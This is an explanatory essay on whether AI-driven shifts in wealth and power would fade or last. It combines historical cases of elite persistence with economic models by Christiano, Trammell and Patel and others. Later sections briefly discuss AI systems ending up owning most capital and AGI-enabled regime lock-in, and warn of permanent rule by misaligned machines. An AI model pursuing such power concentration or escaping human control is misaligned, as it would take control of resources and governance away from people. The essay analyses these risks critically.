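Whether the effect in Germany lasted or faded depends on which estimate of today's wealth share is used. The top 1% wealth share fell by roughly 24 percentage points between 1895 and 1952. If it were returning to its old level and closing half the gap every 100 years, it would have regained about 9 points by now. The estimate of 26% for today's share implies that it has regained only 2 or 3, which looks like a lasting effect. The German Institute for Economic Research's estimate of 35% would imply a recovery of about 11 points, so the effect would look like it was fading, but that estimate uses a different method from the 1952 figure.

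Adjustment can also be fast. Gabaix and colleagues note that top incomes in the United States have risen much faster since the 1970s than the standard model can produce. They suggest that some people, such as successful entrepreneurs, have periods of unusually rapid income growth, or that economic changes have raised high incomes by a larger percentage than low ones. The second kind of change can alter inequality immediately.

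### When an elite loses formal power

The wealth equation takes returns, taxes and wages as given, but rich people can try to change them. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how an elite that loses formal political power through a reform can respond by investing in informal power. Poulos gives the examples of capturing political parties, using violence and keeping opponents from voting.

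Suppose a law that holds down farm wages moves 1 million a year from 10,000 labourers to 100 landowners. Each landowner gains 10,000, so has good reason to spend a few thousand defending the law. Each labourer loses only 100 and may leave the fight to others. If the labourers then gain the right to vote, the law is in greater danger, which gives the landowners a reason to spend more. If they spend enough to cancel out the labourers' new votes, the law stays even though the country has become a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a captured democracy. In their model, the extra spending may offset a reform partly or completely.

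The people at the top can change without the economic system changing much, because newcomers who take over the old elite's party may find the old arrangements useful. Poulos applies this to the American South, citing a study of South Carolina's legislators. The study found that almost two-thirds were planters or farmers in 1850 and 1860, and that two-thirds were lawyers after the Civil War. Even so, a repressive system of tenant farming replaced slavery.

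Several other cases in the table fit this pattern. Colombia's landowners used the courts and the main parties to end a land reform that had hardly affected them. In Chile, politically connected buyers acquired companies under Pinochet, and those companies later recruited politicians from the coalition that had opposed him.

The model fits less well where the elite lost its money as well as its formal power. China's landlords had nothing left to invest in politics. Their grandchildren caught up economically while still largely shut out of the Party, so an elite can recover its economic position without capturing the state. Peru's landowners did have money and allies, but these gave them little protection against an army that wanted to remove them.

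Russia after 2000 is harder to explain with the model. The oligarchs were still extremely rich, so under the model they should have invested heavily in informal power, as they had in the 1990s. Most stayed out of politics instead, because wealth brings influence only if rulers cannot simply seize it, and the state could imprison them and take their companies.

West Germany's parliament imposed the levy of 1952 even though property was secure, elections were free and industrialists had kept their companies. The owners may have used their influence to get easy terms, such as payment in instalments, but the claim that they were powerful would be hard to disprove if even a heavy tax on the rich counted as evidence for it.

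Informal power is hard to observe, so researchers may end up inferring it from the outcome it is supposed to explain. The Chilean research avoids this by counting board seats, bank loans and campaign donations. Nobody has assembled comparable records for most of the other countries in the table.

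## Whether shifts of wealth and power caused by AI would fade, last or grow

Slaveholders' sons had mostly caught up by 1900, and a Norman surname now predicts almost nothing about a person's prospects. Cases like these suggest a reassuring argument about AI. Its strongest version is roughly that AI will make some people extraordinarily rich and may put some governments far ahead of others, but conquests and revolutions did the same. The new owners will die, their heirs will spend or mismanage the money, competitors will copy the technology, and voters or rulers will take a share. On this view, it will hardly matter a few generations later who owned the first machines, so we can treat the shift as a one-off event.

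The closest published version of the one-off claim is an objection that the philosopher William MacAskill describes and rejects in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People commonly object to working on the long-term future on the grounds that the effects of our actions will "wash out" over long enough periods, though they often make an exception for human extinction. This objection is broader than the one-off claim because it covers effects of every kind, not just those on wealth.

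A "one-off" shift could mean one that happens only once, one whose effect fades, or one after which shares stay fixed. It would be safe to ignore who wins only if the effect faded. If the founder of an AI company came to own 1% of the world's wealth and shares then stayed fixed, the founder's heirs would still own 1% in three hundred years.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano began in 2014 with a deliberately crude model. People use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls the inputs controls the output. If everyone reinvested everything, the economy would grow but each person's share of wealth would never change. In practice, some people spend more than others, and their share shrinks. Suppose two groups each own half of the world's wealth. The patient group spends less, so its wealth grows by 5% a year while the other's grows by 4%. The patient group owns 72% after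 a century and over 99% after five centuries. By then almost all wealth belongs to patient investors, and shares stop changing.

The model therefore predicts that the effect of a windfall would last, but would grow only for investors who are more patient than the rest. For example, an heir to 1% of the world's wealth who saves like other large investors would keep a 1% share.

Christiano says the model does not describe the past, and he gives four reasons. Children do not reliably share their parents' values, so a movement that has won over 1% of this generation cannot count on 1% of the next. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of its income, because most income goes to workers. Governments tax or confiscate part of that. Finally, owners die and leave their wealth to managers whose aims differ from theirs. He attributes most of this to the fact that people are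 the world's most important resource, and nobody can control who the next generation will be or what it will want.

Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect of wages is. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction of their income, and the owner of 1% of all capital has no job. If α is capital's share of total income, the owner receives α × 1% of income and supplies that percentage of new capital. When the world's capital has grown by a factor of G,

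owner's share = 1% × G^−(1−α)

| Capital's share of income | Owner's share after capital grows 10-fold | After 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 0.40% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 0.79% | 0.63% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

An owner can resist this by saving more than other people or earning higher returns. Leaving aside taxes and deaths, the owner's share holds steady when

(owner's saving rate ÷ average saving rate) × (owner's return ÷ average return) × α = 1

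It shrinks if the product is below 1 and grows if it is above. With α at 30% and average returns, an owner has to save 3.3 times the average fraction of income to keep it from shrinking. With α at 100%, saving the average fraction is enough. Wages make up most of the b term in the wealth equation, which pulls families towards a common level, and machines that replaced workers would remove those wages.

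Christiano argues that machine intelligence cheap enough to push human wages below subsistence would reverse his other reasons as well. Someone with 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of the machines, collect what they earn and be able to choose their aims. A machine could manage a fortune indefinitely after its owner's death without drifting from the owner's wishes. Christiano also thinks machines might win political representation. If 1% of them shared an owner's values, he sees no particular reason to expect politics to reduce the influence of those values.

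Christiano thinks bad luck would not make shifts of wealth fade. If accidents destroy wealth at random, everyone's wealth grows more slowly. If accidents transfer wealth to others by chance, the recipients in this scenario are mostly machines, so someone who owns 1% of the machines can expect 1% of the windfalls.

The step about political representation is the most speculative, and the whole argument assumes that owners can reliably control their machines' goals. Christiano calls the conclusion "plausible though very far from certain". He tracks whether values persist rather than families. He would count a foundation that pursued its founder's aims for five centuries as persistence even if the founder's descendants were poor, so historical studies of families test his argument only in part. In his model, people receive windfalls only by investing, so it cannot show who would gain during the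 transition. He worries that a large part of the gains might go to machines with aims alien to ours.

### Labour as a brake on capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Piketty had claimed that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel reply that, until now, accumulation has largely corrected itself. As the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Meanwhile, workers become more valuable, so interest rates fall and wages rise.

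How far this correction goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines become relatively cheaper. With technology unchanged,

capital income ÷ labour income is proportional to (capital per worker)^(1 − 1/ε)

Suppose capital starts with 30% of income and capital per worker doubles. If ε, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 18%. If ε is 2, it rises to about 38%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States, whereas Piketty's argument requires that it does.

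Full automation would make it true. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and could earn high wages, but production would not depend on them. Robots would then stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would eventually go to their owners.

The immediate result would be a jump in inequality. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital did equally well, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But poorer households' main asset is often a cheap house, which is useless for building robots. Shares are more useful, and the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of those held by US households, while the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and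 Patel suggest an income Gini of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would then stay at that level if everyone saved the same fraction, earned the same returns, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. It would keep growing only if the rich saved a larger fraction or earned higher returns, as they have in the past. Trammell and Patel expect the gap in returns to persist, because many of the fastest-growing companies are open only to large private investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could help small savers pool their money, which would narrow the gap.

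The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If workers no longer limited production, poor countries could not catch up this way, and each country's income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it had at the start. Natural resources would help only some countries, since such resources earn about 5% of world income.

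### Objections and replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people throughout the economy, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on one more machine always covers depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, machines must earn 33% a year forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

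That would leave only a little more room for fading than Trammell and Patel allow. If capital's share of income were 70%, an owner who saved at the average rate would keep a quarter of their original share of wealth after a hundredfold growth in capital, compared with a twenty-fifth at today's 30%. Saving at 1.4 times that rate would prevent any decline.

Albrecht also disputes their main remedy, a progressive tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of capital income, they will invest only in projects that earn at least 8%, so firms use less equipment and pay workers less. The easier it is to build robots anywhere, the more of the tax falls on wages. This matters while many people still live on wages. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than such a tax would today, but think it worthwhile because they see almost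 no other way to limit inequality.

In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises but objects to several assumptions they leave unstated. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions about machines that can outthink them, and have their property claims respected at any scale. He considers this combination very unlikely. If AIs could own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whom he quotes, likewise expects the human share of capital to fall to zero.

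If this objection is right, wealth and power would change hands again, from human owners to machines, with no sign that they would become less concentrated. The objection therefore does not support the one-off claim.

Ben Thompson replied to the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Thompson finds it odd to imagine such capable machines still under human control and still governed by the property law of 2025. If abundance did arrive, he would expect people's understanding of property rights to change considerably. Mowshowitz also predicts massive redistribution if voters keep real control. On this view, political change would make fortunes fade even if ordinary spending and inheritance no longer eroded them.

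### What a formal model adds

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, built a model in which automation makes wealth more unequal while individual fortunes still come and go. Households save and invest, but each year every household has a small chance, p, of losing all its assets. The long-run return to wealth is then

return = discount rate + p × θ × α

The discount rate is the return people require for waiting, θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises α and therefore returns, so households that avoid disaster accumulate wealth faster. In the simplest version, α equals η, the measure of inequality at the top used earlier for adjustment times.

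| Capital's net share of income, α | Part of the top 1%'s wealth owned by the top 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 79% |

The first row is roughly the value that Moll and colleagues use for the United States. It is far too low, since the real figure is nearly half. In a version with risky investments, the figure is closer to the real one and people move in and out of the top more quickly.

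In the model, whether a family keeps its advantage depends on the value assumed for p. If p is 2%, half of all fortunes disappear within 35 years. Automation then has a lasting effect on the shape of the distribution, but each family's advantage is temporary. If p is zero, the model becomes the textbook one, in which the distribution of wealth has no tendency to change and whoever is ahead at the start stays ahead. Moll and colleagues assumed the losses to represent the hazards of keeping a fortune, so their model cannot be used to determine whether AI would remove those hazards.

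Their evidence concerns an earlier kind of automation, the replacement of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. Their simulation of it reproduced about 75% of the measured rise in inequality among top incomes. They also estimate that the return to investors' wealth, after allowing for economic growth, rose by 0.7 to 2 percentage points between 1980 and 2007. These results support a link between automation and returns, but automating routine office and factory work falls far short of full automation, and the researchers describe the simulation as exploratory.

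### Rulers who need fewer people

Wealth lasts only if those with power allow it. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes, and these people sometimes refuse. Peru's landowners lost their estates because army officers, many from poor provincial families, stopped protecting them. An army of machines would have no such officers. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could make states less accountable and more stable than any before by replacing the people governments need.

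*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how a regime could make itself permanent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The regime would store a detailed record of its aims, with copies in many places and digital error correction to keep them exact, and delegate its work to AI systems that pursue those aims. If the systems' goals might have drifted, it could restart an original copy of the AI to judge whether they had. It would also need enough military and economic dominance to stop rivals. The paper concludes that if a large majority of the world's powers set up such an institution, it could survive for at least millions of years.

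They list the main things that have destabilized institutions so far: foreign intervention, ageing and death, social or technological change that favours new values, and rebellion. Most of these appear in the cases covered earlier. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, China's market reforms followed Mao's death, and rebels drove out the Somozas. MacAskill argues that AI could weaken all four together. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but eventually settles.

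The comparison with roulette shows only that flux can end, because we do not know that societies will run out of upheavals as a ball runs out of speed. Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible rather than likely, and accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution they could not later change. The regime they describe also needs AI systems that reliably share its aims. Researchers do not yet know how to build such systems, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that if this problem remains unsolved, the result may be permanent rule by machines rather than a return to ordinary politics. MacAskill says in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he is not very confident the events he describes will happen. Séb Krier, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that forecasts of this sort rest on many assumptions, any one of which could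 change the answer.

The essay *How to make the future better* describes how a country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent without conquering anyone, by claiming unowned resources in space. The solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so whoever captured it first could outgrow everyone else.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if voters' work became worthless. They argue that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widespread, and not only from the economic power that workers gained through industrialization, which is commonly credited with spreading democracy. They add that citizens who no longer have power through their jobs could find other ways to maintain it, just as people who no longer do physical work can go to the gym. A commenter on the essay replies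 that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a state would have good reason to control any population able to use them. The commenter is more persuasive about the long run, but assumes that the state has already stopped depending on people.

The owners of AI companies would not necessarily benefit from a secure ruler. Russia's richest businessmen kept most of their money after 2000, but only as long as the Kremlin let them. A government with AI that reliably followed its orders would depend even less on private owners, so it could stay in power while they lost their fortunes.

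### The case for fading

Taxes are the most direct way to shrink a new fortune. If a billionaire's wealth would otherwise grow 3 percentage points faster than average, an annual 3% tax on that wealth would remove the advantage. West Germany's 1952 levy shows that an elected parliament can tax owners heavily without putting their companies out of business. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution easier for democracies in one respect, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard.

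Collecting the tax would be harder. Owners can avoid a tax by putting their new investments elsewhere, and Trammell and Patel show that high returns would make this much faster. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor redirects new investment to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital in about a decade at a return of 5% a year, but in less than a year at 100%. Factories that need no workers can also go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would need an international agreement, while Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could enforce one on Earth if they wanted to.

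Giving everyone an equal stake in AI companies would not guarantee lasting equality either, just as Russia's vouchers did not. Trammell and Patel suggest that a government might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, since a family that spent it all could never earn it back. Such a limit would resemble Mexico's ban on selling ejido land, which kept holdings small but seems to have held back investment.

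Governments could also expropriate the new owners. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so they are much harder to hide than gold or a foreign bank account. But expropriation often replaces one elite with another. When Russia resold seized assets, most went to state corporations and Putin's circle. If the same happened with AI, the founders' advantage would fade, but control of the data centres might become more concentrated.

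Competition could erode AI fortunes without any government action. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) models generative AI as narrowing differences in how well people do a given task while moving value towards assets that only a few people own. Overall inequality in the model can rise or fall, depending partly on whether AI stays proprietary or becomes a cheap commodity, and partly on how far firms share their profits with workers. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of earlier technologies usually kept little of the profit. Railways, for example, enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who built the lines. Today's AI companies may therefore lose their lead, but the owners of land, power stations or chip factories could become rich instead.

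AI fortunes could also shrink if investors change their minds about what the companies are worth. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Losses on this scale matter, since falling share prices did more than the hyperinflation to reduce the top wealth share in Germany. But a fortune that falls by three-quarters and then grows by 10% a year recovers in about fifteen years. A crash in AI shares would also leave the chips and data centres intact. Fortunes held in shares are therefore insecure, but a fall in share prices is poor evidence about who will own the machines in fifty years.

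### Each historical force in turn

| Force | Likely effect of AI on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, which narrow gaps in wealth | Weaker, perhaps gone | Good theory, but no economy has automated fully |
| Skills that help ruined families recover | Weaker | Follows from the same theory |
| Spending by the rich | Unclear | Depends on future returns and habits |
| Death and divided inheritances | Weaker if people live much longer or machines manage estates | Speculative |
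| Bad luck and poor management | Probably weaker | Investment theory |
| Newcomers who displace old fortunes | Stronger now, perhaps weaker later | Founders' fortunes today, theory for later |
| Taxes | Could go either way | Economists disagree about who would pay |
| Higher returns for the rich | Probably stronger | Growth of private companies |
| Political capture | Probably stronger | Little direct evidence |
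| War and expropriation | Unclear | Arguments about lock-in |

If machines did the work, losses of wealth would last as well as gains, because a family stripped of its property could no longer use its skills to recover. Chinese landlords' grandchildren probably recovered in part because employers paid for the skills and habits their families had passed on. Trammell and Patel expect parents' knowledge, culture and genes to matter less and less for children's wealth, which would depend on how much the parents owned and how much of it they passed on. In the two-layer model, underlying status might survive but would no longer raise measured wealth.

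Spending has been the largest drain on American fortunes. On Blanchet's estimates, returns would have to rise by about 6 percentage points to cover the top 1%'s spending if they earned nothing from work. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% under full automation, which would be more than enough. But everyone else's capital would also grow faster, so relative wealth would depend on who spent a larger share of their returns. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. A family with $200,000 that lives on $40,000 a year spends all its returns and gets no richer, while a family with $200 million that spends $4 million a year gets 18% richer each year.

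Longer lives would probably concentrate wealth only slowly. By Blanchet's figures, births and deaths reduce the average wealth of the top 1% by about 0.7% a year after accounting for inheritance. Ending death would therefore add at most 0.7% a year, though that is enough to double a fortune's relative size in a century.

Better investment advice could do more. In the earlier example, a fortune grew by half in good periods and shrank by 40% in bad ones, so one of each turned 100 into 90. An investor who put only a quarter of the fortune into the same gamble each period and kept the rest in cash would gain 12.5% or lose 10%, so one good and one bad period would turn 100 into about 101. This follows the Kelly rule, which sizes bets so that the logarithm of wealth grows as fast as possible on average. Trammell and Patel argue that, if people save at the same rate and have the same opportunities,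 those who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. AI advisers could make investing this way routine for any owner willing to take their advice.

The rise of newcomers is the clearest example of a force that AI now strengthens. AI has created large fortunes for founders and early employees who did not start among the richest. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once machines that someone owns do the work of entrepreneurs. A new company's profits would then go to existing investors.

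Political capture has attracted more opinion than measurement. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that today's extreme inequality of wealth and political influence will make AI's harmful effects worse than they would have been in the more equal America of the 1950s or 1960s. The investor Paul Graham, quoted by Mowshowitz, says he could once claim that technology billionaires did not turn their wealth into political power, but no longer can. Both are judgements about the United States today. The Chilean method of counting board seats, loans and donations would be a better test.

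War and expropriation are the hardest to judge because they depend on how many powers have advanced AI. One dominant state could prevent wars and leave property alone for as long as it chose, or it could seize everything. Several rivals might fight each other, which could shrink large fortunes, as wars and the taxes that paid for them helped to do in the twentieth century. MacAskill thinks even rivals could settle into a permanent balance if defence became much easier than attack, in which case owners would not lose their wealth to conquest or the cost of war.
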